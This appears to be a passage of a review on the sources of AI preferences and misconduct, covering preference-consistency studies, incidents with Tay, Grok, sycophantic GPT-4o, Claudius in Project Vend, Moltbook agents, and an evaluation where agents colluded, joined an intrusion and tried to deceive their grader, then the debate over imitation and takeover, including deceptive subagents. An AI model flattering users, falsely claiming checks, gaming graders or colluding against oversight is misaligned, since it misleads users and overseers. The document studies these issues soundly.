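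Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, found a similar problem with quantities when models judge what a person would pay. If someone would pay €3 for bread and €8 for cheese, they should pay at most €5 to swap the bread for the cheese. The models' prices weren't consistent in this way, and no single utility function could reproduce them. These judgements concern another person's preferences, so they don't directly test the model's own, but they are another reason to trust a model's rankings more than its exchange rates.

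The context effects are not clearly a fault. A language model that favours one country in a school essay and another in a video script may be writing what each user wants, as a ghostwriter would. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate changes in the model's preferences from changes in what it infers the user expects. User expectations are a less convincing explanation for differences on factual questions, because which country has the higher life expectancy doesn't depend on who is asking. Yet 31% of the comparisons on the two factual traits showed a significant difference, compared with 40% on matters of taste.

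Among the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context and Llama 3.1 8B the least. Five models can't establish a trend, and a weak model's choices may be too noisy for differences between contexts to show. Still, more capable models seem to contradict themselves less across questions of the same form, while their answers continue to depend on the task. A more capable model can probably tell a school essay from a Reddit post more reliably, so it can respond to more differences between tasks.

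### Choices about time

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) asked a model to choose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum, up to $500,000, in ten years. Either choice is reasonable if there is no deadline. But if the money is needed within one to five years, the first option is correct because only it arrives in time. The researchers varied the order and labels of the options, the size of the larger sum and the deadline.

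With no deadline, the small model Qwen3-4B kept the same preference when the options changed places. With a deadline of one to five years, it chose the impossible option about half the time because it chose by position. The labels and the size of the reward made little difference. A test without deadlines would therefore have made the model's preferences look more stable than they were.

The result also suggests that order effects don't always express indifference. A system that understood the deadline would have no reason to be indifferent between money that arrives in time and money that doesn't, so choosing by position here looks like a failure to apply the deadline. Of the 30 models compared, only leading commercial ones, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude family, chose correctly at least 95% of the time. The smaller Claude models did so with a simple rule that failed at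 longer deadlines.

### Several orderings held at once

The usual method treats every inconsistency as noise around one ranking. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026), a model instead holds several rankings, each consistent in itself, and uses one of them at a time. Suppose the shop assistant is equally likely to reason in any of three ways:

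- Honesty puts the customer first, then charity, then the till.
- Practicality puts charity first, then the till, then the customer, because tracing the customer costs more than ten euros.
- Loyalty to the employer puts the till first, then the customer, then charity, because staff shouldn't give the shop's money away.

Two of the three rankings prefer the customer to charity, two prefer charity to the till, and two prefer the till to the customer. Combining them produces the 67% cycle described earlier, even though each ranking is consistent on its own. In voting theory, this is called Condorcet's paradox. Chawla and colleagues suggest that language models may behave like such a group of voters because they learn from millions of authors with incompatible values, and then from many raters who also disagree.

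The researchers first tested whether a single ranking with noise could explain the choices of seven open-weight models. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, then under the usual noise models A must beat C at least 70% of the time. In the shop, the customer should beat the till at least 67% of the time but does so only 33% of the time, a shortfall of 33 percentage points (calculated from unrounded figures). They averaged these shortfalls over all triples of items and simulated how large the average would be by chance.

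The models compared jokes, the populations of cities, the half-lives of isotopes, and people whom a runaway car might hit. The last task came from the Moral Machine, a large online survey of human judgements. In one cycle, GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. A single ranking failed to explain the choices in nearly every combination of model and task, and it still failed when the wording and order were fixed. But with those fixed, the typical excess over chance ranged from 0.02 to about 9 percentage points. With deviations of this size, a single scale could still correctly predict the more frequent choice for most pairs.

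The proposed alternative gives each ranking $k$ a weight $\pi_k$, a set of scores $\theta_k$ and a probability $\alpha_k$ of choosing at random. The chance of picking option $i$ over option $j$ is then

$$p_{ij} = \sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + \frac{1-\alpha_k}{1+e^{-(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk})}}\right]$$

Chawla and colleagues fitted mixtures of up to five rankings and tested the predictions on pairs left out of the fit. In most cases, the mixture predicted these choices at least as well as a single ranking. The gains were largest for moral dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and city populations. Chawla and colleagues plot the improvement for each model and task but give no overall figure, so the overall size of the advantage is unclear.

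They also report an effective number of rankings, which takes the weights into account. Two equally common rankings count as 2, and a split of 90% to 10% counts as about 1.4.

| Who chose | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 |
| People in the Moral Machine | 2.57 | – |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 |

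The table omits two Qwen models because the fit was unreliable for one of the tasks. The highest number is also doubtful because it is close to the permitted maximum of five, and the method was less accurate in simulations with that many rankings.

A mixture of rankings doesn't explain all the inconsistency. OLMo 3 7B had one of the largest shortfalls on half-lives, about 8 percentage points, yet the fit produced only one ranking. Something else must cause the contradictions there, perhaps errors that affect several comparisons in the same way. Chawla and colleagues say their method can't distinguish such errors from multiple rankings. Several rankings also don't always mean several systems of value, because a model can rank the same facts in different ways. DeepSeek-R1 14B, for example, ranked Denver third by population in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one.

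The persona selection model described earlier suggests a further test. If each ranking belongs to a character, the character should usually persist within a conversation, so answers to several dilemmas in one conversation should reflect the same ranking. The fitted model instead draws a new ranking for each comparison. Gu and colleagues warn that models often give answers that agree with their earlier ones in the same chat, so researchers could test whether an answer to one dilemma predicts the answer to another that seems unrelated.

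### Comparison with people

The Moral Machine data, the closest human comparison, also take more than one ranking to describe. The most common ranking, with a weight of 59%, favors children and pregnant women. Another, with a weight of 26%, favors doctors and executives. Gemma 4 31B followed a ranking similar to the first and showed no sign of the second. Its choices on this task were more uniform than people's, while those of some other models were more mixed.

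However, the human figure combines answers from many people, who might each have a stable ranking but disagree with one another, whereas the model's figure comes from one system answering repeatedly. To find out whether a model is less stable than an individual, researchers would have to give the same people the same pairs several times, in both orders and within different writing tasks, which these studies didn't do. Perfect consistency would be the wrong standard, since the participants in Park's simulation study didn't always repeat their own answers either.

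Choices between money now and money later allow a more direct comparison of preferences. On a standard questionnaire, Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that models discounted the future three to eight times less steeply than people. The usual formula for people divides a future sum by $1+kD$, where $D$ is the delay in days and $k$ is the discount rate. At the human rate of 0.013, €100 due in 100 days is worth about €43 now. At 0.004, about a third of the human rate, it is worth about €71. Mazeika and colleagues found that this type of formula described models' choices better as the models got larger, so the models may have copied the way people discount the future, but not how steeply they do it.

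### Noise, preference and the role of imitation

A measured preference can change even when the underlying one doesn't, because a model may make more errors in one test than in another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore estimates preferences and errors together. It uses fifteen kinds of choice test and compares the results with preferences inferred from strategic games. In its formula for the tests, a model is less predictable when two options are close in value, and it occasionally chooses at random.

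Suppose the shop assistant returns an overpayment 98% of the time, except when it lapses and picks between returning and keeping the money at random. If one wording causes lapses in 10% of cases and another in 40%, the measured rates of return are 93% and 79%, even though the assistant's preference hasn't changed. But random lapses can't make it keep the money more than half the time. If it does so under one wording, and the researchers have balanced the order of the options, something other than the lapse rate must have changed.

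Lapses can also distort exchange rates. If two outcomes have utilities of 2 and 1 relative to "no change", and the model chooses at random in 20% of cases, the calculated ratio falls from 2.0 to about 1.6 unless researchers allow for the lapses. This could explain some of the variation in exchange rates between writing tasks. Random lapses do not explain significant changes in rank well, however, because they bring all the choices closer to 50% without changing their order.

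The remaining instability could come from imitation, since a model that imitates many authors should reproduce their disagreements, and its preferences should vary with the kind of text it is writing. Trhlik and colleagues consider pre-training the likely cause because the effect appeared in models from three countries and with two kinds of architecture. But all five models had also gone through post-training, which could produce the same pattern, for instance by rewarding models for matching what each user seems to want.

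None of these studies shows that imitation itself causes the instability, because they measured finished models without varying what the models had copied. They also didn't establish that the preferences were copied. In the coin-flip test described earlier, for example, a systematic preference between tasks appeared only after post-training. Researchers could test the cause directly by pre-training one model on authors who share a ranking and another on authors who disagree, with the same subjects and the same mix of essays, articles and posts. If only the second model showed cycles and changes between contexts, the disagreement it had copied would be the cause. If both did, researchers would have to look at how the networks learn or at the measurements.

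## Observations of systems in use

Once a system is in public use, nobody controls what it copies or what pressures it faces. People try to provoke it, tasks run for weeks, and other AI systems reply to it. In several cases, the developer has published an explanation of what went wrong, or outside researchers have collected enough data to test an explanation.

### Copying a crowd

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot meant to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24, on Twitter. Fortune (2016) reported that day that Microsoft had trained Tay on anonymised public data and that Tay recorded its conversations to adapt to each person. Within hours it was repeating users' racially charged remarks, and it went on to produce its own, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Microsoft took Tay offline and, two days after the launch, apologised.

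Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) blames a coordinated attack by some users, who exploited a vulnerability in Tay. The company had built filters, run user studies and prepared for many kinds of abuse, but had overlooked this specific attack. It didn't say what the vulnerability was, so it is unclear how much Tay learned from its attackers. A program can repeat an insult on request without learning anything. Insults that Tay wasn't told to repeat are better evidence of learning, although those could also have come from its original data.

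Any system that learns by imitating public messages is vulnerable to a hostile minority, because people who send more messages have more influence on it. Suppose 100,000 people talk to a chatbot. If 1,000 of them send 200 hostile messages each and everyone else sends two friendly ones, the hostile 1% supplies slightly more than half of the messages. Before Tay, Microsoft had good experience with XiaoIce, a chatbot used by some 40 million people in China, and wondered whether the idea would work in a very different culture. Tay's failure doesn't answer that question, because Tay, unlike XiaoIce, was also the target of an organised attack.

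On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", the name of a character in the video game *Wolfenstein* (Michigan Public, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025). Grok's posts resembled Tay's, but xAI gave a different cause. An update late the previous evening had brought back old instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's account, in which its engineers experimented with the instructions and traced the behaviour to three of them. The first was not to worry about offending people who are politically correct, the second was to reflect the tone and context of the post Grok was answering, and the third was to reply "just like a human" and be engaging. According to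 xAI, these lines led Grok to go along with earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, when it should have refused.

On this account, Grok hadn't learned anything from X's users. A hateful thread affected Grok's reply in that thread but didn't change the network's weights. Imitation still explains part of what happened. In the text that language models learn from, a person who replies to extremists in their own tone is often another extremist. Post-training normally makes a model unlikely to reply this way, and the instructions seem to have weakened that restraint.

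xAI's experiments are causal evidence that the instructions mattered. The company went further and called the cause independent of the underlying language model, in a statement that KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes. That claims too much. It was the model that turned a request to match people's tone into praise for Hitler, and a different model might have refused. Musk's own explanation, which PolitiFact reports, was that Grok had been too eager to please, and that could well be a trait of the model. Engadget also notes that some of the replies contained Nazi references that nobody had prompted, which the mirroring of a thread doesn't easily explain. Giving the same threads and instructions to several other models would show how much depended on Grok.

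A week later xAI described two problems with its newer model, Grok 4, in a statement that the blogger Willison (2025) reproduced. When users asked for its surname, Grok 4 searched the web, found jokes about the earlier episode and answered "MechaHitler". When they asked for its opinion on a topic, it looked up what xAI or Musk had said in order to agree with the company. Looking up the company's view fits the theory of appropriateness well, because many employees who speak for a firm would do the same. The surname answer shows that a system can copy an earlier system's misconduct even without any training.

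### Learning what people like to hear

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the system's instructions two days later to limit the damage, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an "early assessment" of why an update made ChatGPT sycophantic. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

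Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan, and the main reward scores a candid answer one point higher than a flattering one. A new signal that favours the flattering answer by 0.6 points leaves the candid one ahead by 0.4, and a second change of the same size would do the same on its own. With both changes, the flattering answer leads by 0.2, and reinforcement learning starts to favour it. Engineers who tested each change separately would have seen no reversal.

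Flattery is common in human writing, so the model must have learned how to flatter in pre-training. Training on people's approval explains the sudden increase in flattery better than imitation does. In the first section, such training made an AI shop assistant more honest than the cashiers it had imitated, because the raters were judging how it treated someone else. A ChatGPT user who presses the thumbs-up button is often judging a remark about herself. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first explanation, which was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Anthropic likewise notes that training on human feedback can make models more sycophantic.

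OpenAI's tests before the release had mostly gone well. A small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, but one of the measures in such trials is the thumbs-up rating, which the model had just been trained to earn. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no test for flattery that could have confirmed their impression, and it released the update because the other results were good.

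### Human habits in a machine

When someone asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, it wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Marks and colleagues attribute such language to the human characters that a model learns to simulate. This wording alone is weak evidence that the model thinks it is human, because most writing about evolution uses "our" and the model may be following that convention.

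Chowdhury and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro, and to have made a mistake copying a number by hand because the line had wrapped on the screen. Programmers often write that they ran something on their laptop, so the model could have copied the claim from them. But if graders prefer answers that appear to have been checked, reinforcement learning would also reward false claims of checking. Either or both processes could have contributed, and the wording of the claim doesn't show which did.

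Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. Its instructions described it as a digital agent that could have staff at Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the experiment, do physical work for it. On 31 March Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs, who didn't exist. When an employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another supplier. It also claimed to have signed its contract with Andon Labs in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the address of the cartoon family in *The Simpsons*.

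The next morning Claudius promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Staff objected that a language model can't wear clothes, and it tried to email Anthropic's security team several times. Then it realised it was 1 April. Its notes described a meeting that never took place, in which security told it that it had been modified to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. After that it behaved normally again.

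Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode. Imitation plausibly explains its content, because the shop owners in a model's training text have bodies, attend meetings and sign contracts. Once the conversation included an invented contract signing, further human details became more likely. But imitation doesn't explain the timing, because the model could have imitated those characters at any point in the month.

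The shop's discounts are less strange but are better evidence of whether conduct lasts. Customers talked Claudius into giving them discount codes and free products. One employee questioned the 25% discount for Anthropic staff, who made up about 99% of customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and, after more discussion, announced that it would end discount codes, but was offering them again within days. Anthropic suspects that training as a helpful assistant had made the model too willing to agree to requests. If so, a habit stored in the weights outlasted a conclusion that existed only in messages and notes, as Leibo's group would predict. Poor memory is another possible reason, because the shop's full history was too long for the model to read at once.

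Besides the apparent panic while playing *Pokémon* described earlier, Gemini models have expressed extreme distress over difficult programming tasks. Marks and colleagues think this probably happens because the network predicts how a human in the Assistant's position would feel. They argue that training for success is unlikely to have rewarded panic that accompanied worse play. This makes human text a more likely source than reinforcement learning, though not the only possible one. For example, users may have approved of emotional language in ordinary conversation, and the habit could then have spread to games.

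### Agents among agents

Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum whose members are AI agents, opened in January 2026. *Social Simulacra in the Wild (2026)* describes how each agent periodically checks the feed, posts, comments and votes without a person directing each action. In 100 days about 179,000 agents produced 3.1 million posts.

A few posts on Moltbook get most of the attention, as is typical of human forums, but the distribution is more lopsided. According to work cited in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026), the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes. This doesn't show whether the agents affect each other. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) raises the possibility that the site is mostly a thin imitation of human behaviour online, with little sustained exchange.

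Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, looked for influence in what agents wrote over time. They converted posts into lists of numbers that represent meaning, so that posts on similar subjects lie close together. They took ten consecutive posts by an agent, picked out the 30% with the most votes and the 30% with the fewest, and measured how far the agent's next ten posts lay from each group. Suppose the agent's average post starts 0.30 from both groups. If its next ten posts are 0.25 from the popular group and 0.33 from the unpopular one, the agent has moved a net 0.08 towards what the community liked.

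The average net move was about zero, and the results looked almost the same when the researchers shuffled the votes at random. Commenting on a post had no visible effect either. In the 20 posts after a comment, agents came no closer to the subject of the post they had commented on than to the subjects of other posts from the same day. Li, Li and Zhou call this interaction without influence, and they suspect that an agent's subjects come from its underlying model or its initial instructions.

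*MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, reaches a different conclusion. Agents posted more after receiving many upvotes, and their posts moved away from the personas they had declared. They also adopted the habits of particular communities and objected when others broke them. These findings could be compatible with the earlier ones, since an agent can post more often without changing its subject, and can drift from its persona without moving towards popular posts. Measures of subject matter could also miss a newly adopted greeting or format. The rise in posting after upvotes is a correlation, and an agent's busy periods could produce both the upvotes and the extra posts.

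A community can develop its own character even if none of its members change. If a forum has ten agents that write about engineering and ten that write about everything, and eight of the second group leave, the share of engineering specialists rises from 50% to 83%. Li, Han and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, a study of 42 Moltbook forums over 18 weeks. Posts became significantly more alike in 12 forums and less alike in eight, while the forums' vocabularies generally moved apart. Long-term members didn't converge. Newcomers already resembled the forum they joined, and agents that fitted in stayed active longer.

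Newcomers to human forums, by contrast, often adopt the local vocabulary. Votes on Moltbook slightly favoured typical posts. When a post's similarity to its community was 0.1 higher, on a scale where 1 means identical in direction, its score plus one was about 3% higher. Li, Han and colleagues suggest that such votes help keep conforming agents active. But an agent's owner may do some of the sorting, by writing instructions that steer it to a forum or by switching it off when it attracts little interest.

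Moods spread only a little between AI agents. Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha (2026), in *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks*, used a classifier to label posts and comments as negative, neutral or positive. Negative posts drew 3.6 times as many comments as neutral ones, much as negative content draws attention from people. But 53% of replies to negative messages were neutral and only 30% were negative. About 20% of all comments were negative, so negative replies were about 1.5 times as common after a negative message as among comments overall. This agrees with *MoltNet*'s finding that early hostility in a thread leads to more conflict later in it. There was little sign that negativity carried over from one day to the next.

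Both patterns make sense if agents respond mainly to the text in front of them. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) calls this "short-horizon contextual conditioning" and suggests that it can be mistaken for social learning. The paper also attributes the existential distress in some agents' posts to language learned entirely from human experience. Researchers disagree about how much the agents remember. Li, Li and Zhou list the site among those whose agents have memory, while Li, Han and colleagues describe agents that lack explicit memory of their own past.

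*Form Without Function* (2026) uses changes in the agents' instructions to separate possible causes of their behaviour. The amount of posting, commenting, voting and spam changed with the instructions, sometimes overnight, so the instructions probably drive these behaviours. The flattering tone and uniform vocabulary persisted, and the paper attributes them to the models. It remains unclear whether the models acquired them from human text or from post-training.

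People may be responsible for some of the apparent imitation. According to the headline of a news report listed in *When Agents Talk* (2026), an exposed database let anyone take control of any agent on the site. Posts that a person wrote or dictated would resemble human posts, and the archives don't reliably mark them.

In an evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI gave each of about 1,200 agents a cybersecurity task in a separate environment. Brennan and colleagues recount that the agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that many AI developers use. The investigators found that much of the activity was aimed at understanding or deceiving the grading system rather than at the tasks. They also found that some agents refused, held back, or helped others with no benefit to themselves.

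All of these behaviours, including the cheating, have precedents in human conduct. Helping without benefiting from it could come from the many descriptions of cooperation in human text, but training an assistant to be helpful could also produce it. One would expect training that rewards high scores to produce an interest in the grader, though people also study how their examiners mark. Brennan and colleagues state that the observations don't establish how the agents acquired their behaviour.

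The number of participants does not show that agents copied one another's misconduct, since many might have acted the same way alone. Researchers could test this in a closed simulation by giving one group of agents no messages, a second group messages from agents that refuse, and a third group messages from agents that join in. If participation rose only in the third group, the example of others would be part of the cause.

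### Why the cause is hard to trace

Public use exposes failures that laboratory tests miss, partly because of its scale. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 conversations, a test of 10,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of finding it, while a service with a million conversations a day will produce about ten cases daily. Testing also missed these failures for other reasons. Tay's attackers used a method that Microsoft hadn't thought to test, and Claudius had been running for weeks before it described itself as wearing a blazer. OpenAI looked at how much users liked the new model but had no measure of whether it flattered them. Microsoft concluded from Tay that developers can't predict every misuse without learning from mistakes, often in public.

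A failure in a deployed system is hard to trace to a stage of training. A false claim to have a body could come from pre-training, from example answers written by people, from rewards, or from something in the conversation. To find the source, a developer would need to keep a copy of the model from each stage, replay the conversation to each copy many times, and repeat this with different instructions. Outsiders seldom have the copies or the full conversation.

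Even this comparison would need careful interpretation, because a pre-trained model will readily continue a story about a human shopkeeper. If it also promised to wear a blazer, we would know that the promise came from pre-training, but not why post-training failed to stop the Assistant from making it.

xAI did part of this work when it tested Grok's instructions, although it published no comparison between stages of training. OpenAI could compare the new GPT-4o with the old one, which is good evidence that the update caused the flattery. Finding out which part of the update was responsible is more expensive. With just the three changes that OpenAI named, separating their individual and combined effects would take eight versions of the model, one for each combination.

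## The dispute over whether imitating people is a safe route to advanced AI

The failures of Tay, Grok and Claudius did limited harm, partly because those systems could do little. People might be unable to correct a fault in a system that surpassed them at nearly all intellectual work, usually called artificial superintelligence (ASI). Researchers disagree about whether imitating people would keep such a system safe, and about whether an imitator could become that capable. Nobody can test this yet, so both sides rely mostly on reasoning, much of it in blog posts and their comments.

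### Doing what no human has done

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue that an AI that gained total control over humanity and let everyone die would be easy to tell from a person, and so would be a very poor imitation. Nobody has ever gained such control, and very few people who had it would let everyone die. Training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from people, and a more capable learner should get closer. They conclude that anyone who predicts that an imitator will cause human extinction needs a careful argument for every step.

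The conclusion covers only extinction, so ordinary wrongdoing is still possible. A perfect clone of the cashiers in the first section would still keep the customer's money three times in ten. The conclusion is also limited to systems that learn purely by imitation, whereas today's assistants are also trained with reinforcement learning. Cohen and Hutter regard systems trained to plan over the long term as competently as possible as a real danger, and they want regulators to restrict those systems without burdening imitators.

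History also gives some reason to doubt that imitating people is safe. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Steven Byrnes (2026) points out to a reader that Stalin won dictatorial control over 200 million people with a single human-level mind. Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would learn as he thinks the brain does, adds that anyone who could build one AI with the abilities of the mathematician John von Neumann could almost certainly run a million of them, cooperating at superhuman speed. No person has ever been in that position, so an AI that imitates people would have to extrapolate what a person would do there, and even an accurate extrapolation might not be reassuring.

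### A hidden agent inside the imitator

Cohen and Hutter answer six objections, most of which involve some part of the imitator taking over the whole. They can deal with four of them fairly quickly:

| Objection | How the imitator becomes dangerous | Cohen and Hutter's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Cartesian demon (Paul Christiano, 2016) | It suspects that intelligent beings are broadcasting its data, and copies the harmful "mistakes" they would insert | The same hypothesis without the beings is simpler and explains the data equally well |
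| Simplicity of optimality (David Krueger, 2019) | "Achieve X optimally" is a simpler idea than "achieve X as a person would", so it learns the first | Even very thorough human work looks nothing like seizing the world to make sure of X |
| Character destiny (Gwern Branwen, 2022) | It concludes that it is in a story about a superintelligence and continues the story | A human author can't write a plan for taking over the world that would really work |
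| Rational subroutine (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2023) | Simulating people's planning requires an ability to plan, which it then uses for its own ends | A plan computed inside the network does nothing unless something carries it out |

Christiano thinks only that his objection might be correct, and Branwen offered his as a story plausible enough to discuss. The other two objections, the attention director and deceptive alignment, take longer to explain.

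Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, argued in 2008 that high-quality prediction may require a part of the system that chooses what to work on. For example, a network predicting the next word of a shop manager's email can't consider everything, so some part of it has to choose whether to work on her mood, her spelling or the state of the shop's accounts. Yudkowsky argued that this part would choose with the goal of predicting accurately. Since most goals are easier to reach with more resources, it would try to take control of humanity first, because that would let it predict best.

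Cohen and Hutter reply that this part can pursue a goal only by using beliefs about what its choices do. So far, the only effect it could observe from its choices has been on the computation that leads to the prediction. It could believe that its choices affect only this short computation, or that they set the state of a physical computer on Earth and could affect the world through it. Both beliefs fit its experience equally well, but the first is simpler, so a learner that favours simple explanations will adopt it and have no reason to look for a way to affect the world outside the computation.

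Cohen and Hutter argue that the second set of beliefs would take extra information to describe, even if the network already needs a detailed picture of Earth, including the computer it runs on, to predict people. Choosing means comparing actions, including ones the agent won't take, but a picture of Earth contains only what the computer actually does. The agent would need a further rule for inserting each imagined action into the picture, and physics doesn't supply one. If that rule took 20 bits to describe, a Bayesian learner of the kind discussed earlier would start by giving it about a millionth of the weight, and nothing in training would raise it.

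This works best for a network that learns from fixed records. If a system kept training on web pages it helped to write, its earlier choices would affect its later data. Those effects would be irrelevant to an attention director that aimed only at the current prediction, but one that aimed at accuracy over many predictions could improve its accuracy by making people easier to predict.

The deceptive alignment objection adapts an argument that Evan Hubinger and colleagues made in 2019. In this scenario, the network contains a subagent, a part with its own goal. The subagent believes that it is running on a computer, that training will alter it if it predicts badly, and that its outputs will one day affect the world. It imitates people well during training to avoid being altered, then pursues its own goal after release. Until then, it would behave like an honest imitator.

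Hubinger and colleagues' examples concern reinforcement learning, so Cohen and Hutter say that the argument still has to be made for imitators. They doubt that an imitator would acquire the necessary beliefs, because training strengthens whatever helps with the current prediction, and believing in a world that continues after the next update doesn't help. They also argue that a subagent couldn't discover, as a fact of physics, that some later version of the network is "itself".

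Cohen and Hutter also doubt that the subagent could survive training. To imitate a cashier, the network needs a part that predicts what the cashier would do. The subagent only approves that part's answer each time, and a fixed "yes" would do the same job. The subagent's weights would be more useful for something else, such as recognising unusual cashiers, so training should gradually repurpose them. The subagent can't prevent this, since refusing to approve the answer would only bring a larger correction. If the two parts share weights, Cohen and Hutter expect the unused function to decay, as a network's ability to recognise musicians would if its training switched entirely to pictures.

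They say the argument is not conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built. It is weakest when the imitator is already almost perfect. Training then pushes each weight by close to zero on average, so the subagent is subject only to random changes and any preference for simplicity in the training. Unused behaviour can also last in current models. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiment, a trace of misconduct survived training on 10,000 good conversations and reappeared when the model was given a suitable reminder. The misconduct was only a habit, with no sign of a plan behind it, but it lasted even though nothing in the later training favoured keeping it.

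### Predicting people and being one

Cohen and Hutter's argument assumes that the better a model predicts people, the more closely it resembles them. In a 2023 essay, Yudkowsky argued that language models are predictors rather than imitators, and that predicting people can require more ability than being a person. For example, someone can easily multiply 89 by 97 and write the product before the factors, as "8,633, 89, 97". A network that has seen only "8,633" must factor it to predict the rest, and there is no known practical method for doing this when the primes have hundreds of digits. Ordinary text contains milder cases. For instance, a network needs some knowledge of chemistry to predict a measurement that a chemist only had to copy from an instrument.

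A predictor may therefore exceed human abilities, and its internal workings may not resemble human thought. *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes* and its sequel, *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, present this dispute as a fictional debate between a pessimist, Doomimir, and an optimist, Simplicia. In the first, they discuss the repetition trap, in which a model starts repeating itself endlessly. Doomimir takes it as a warning that good behaviour disappears in unfamiliar conditions. Simplicia answers that the model's abilities disappear too, since a few lines of code could produce the same output. In the sequel, they discuss Doomimir's comparison of a language model to an alien actress, which Simplicia finds unconvincing.

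Simplicia's point matters because a system that becomes incompetent in strange situations is much less dangerous than one that competently pursues the wrong aim. But the repetition trap is only one kind of failure, and the cheating models described earlier stayed competent while they misbehaved.

Byrnes rejects Yudkowsky's argument, which he calls more pessimistic than his own. He holds that a pre-trained model gets its abilities by turning predictions directly into acts, so it writes the word that it expects a person to write. The people it predicts are mostly not ruthless, so its acts aren't either. Cohen and Hutter's answer to the rational subroutine supports him. To predict the manager's scheme for a new shop, a network may have to work out the scheme, but the result is a set of numbers in memory that helps to choose the next word, and nothing carries out the scheme by sending the emails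 or signing the lease.

Still, Yudkowsky has identified a risk for later training. A network may have abilities that it doesn't show while continuing human text, and reinforcement learning could put them to use.

### Amplifying an imitated human

If an imitator is safe but no more capable than a person, one could try to combine many imitators into a more capable system. Paul Christiano worked out the best-known schemes of this kind in the 2010s. In one, a person divides a hard question into smaller ones and passes them to copies of herself, who can do the same. If each copy works for an hour and consults ten others, down to three levels below the first, the answer draws on 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 hours of work.

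Developers would then train a network to give the answer directly, without the 1,111 hours. In the next round, the person would consult copies of that network, and the process would repeat. Christiano called the consulting step amplification and the training step distillation. The hope was that the network would become much more capable than a person while every step remained one that a sensible person had taken. In 2018 Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei tested a version on simple algorithmic problems.

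Byrnes raises a strong objection to the first step in a discussion with a reader. In his example, competent adults from a century before linear algebra existed have to invent the subject together, each working for an hour and leaving notes for the next. Byrnes thinks they would fail however many of them there were, because matrices, bases, eigenvectors and the rest depend on one another, and understanding them well enough to add anything takes far more than an hour. He mentions loosely related experiments by the research organisation Ought between about 2018 and 2020, including some on "relay programming".

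Distillation partly avoids this objection because each round changes the network's weights, so later copies could start with a better grasp of the subject. But the argument for safety then depends on every round of training preserving the person's values as well as her answers.

### Mild imitators and ruthless planners

Byrnes mainly argues that imitating people won't lead to advanced AI without a further invention. An AI that could found and run companies for years, or create new sciences, would be choosing actions that it had almost no chance of finding at random. He sees two ways it could find them in practice.

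Byrnes contrasts imitation with consequentialism, in which the system has goals about the future and searches for actions that achieve them, as reinforcement learning agents and planning programs do. He expects consequentialist systems to be ruthless by default. If the goal is for a person to be happy, such a system could achieve it by drugging her by force. Penalizing it for lying would, in effect, penalize it for getting caught. Systems that imitate people don't share this tendency, because the people they copy aren't ruthless.

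Byrnes argues that superintelligence will be ruthless unless someone invents a way to prevent it, whether or not language models move far beyond human data. If they continue to get their abilities mostly from imitation, they will never get that far, and a different kind of AI will reach superintelligence. If someone does find a way to take them far beyond human data, it will require the full power of consequentialism. Byrnes thinks the first case is more likely. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he predicts that such an AI wouldn't be even slightly nice.

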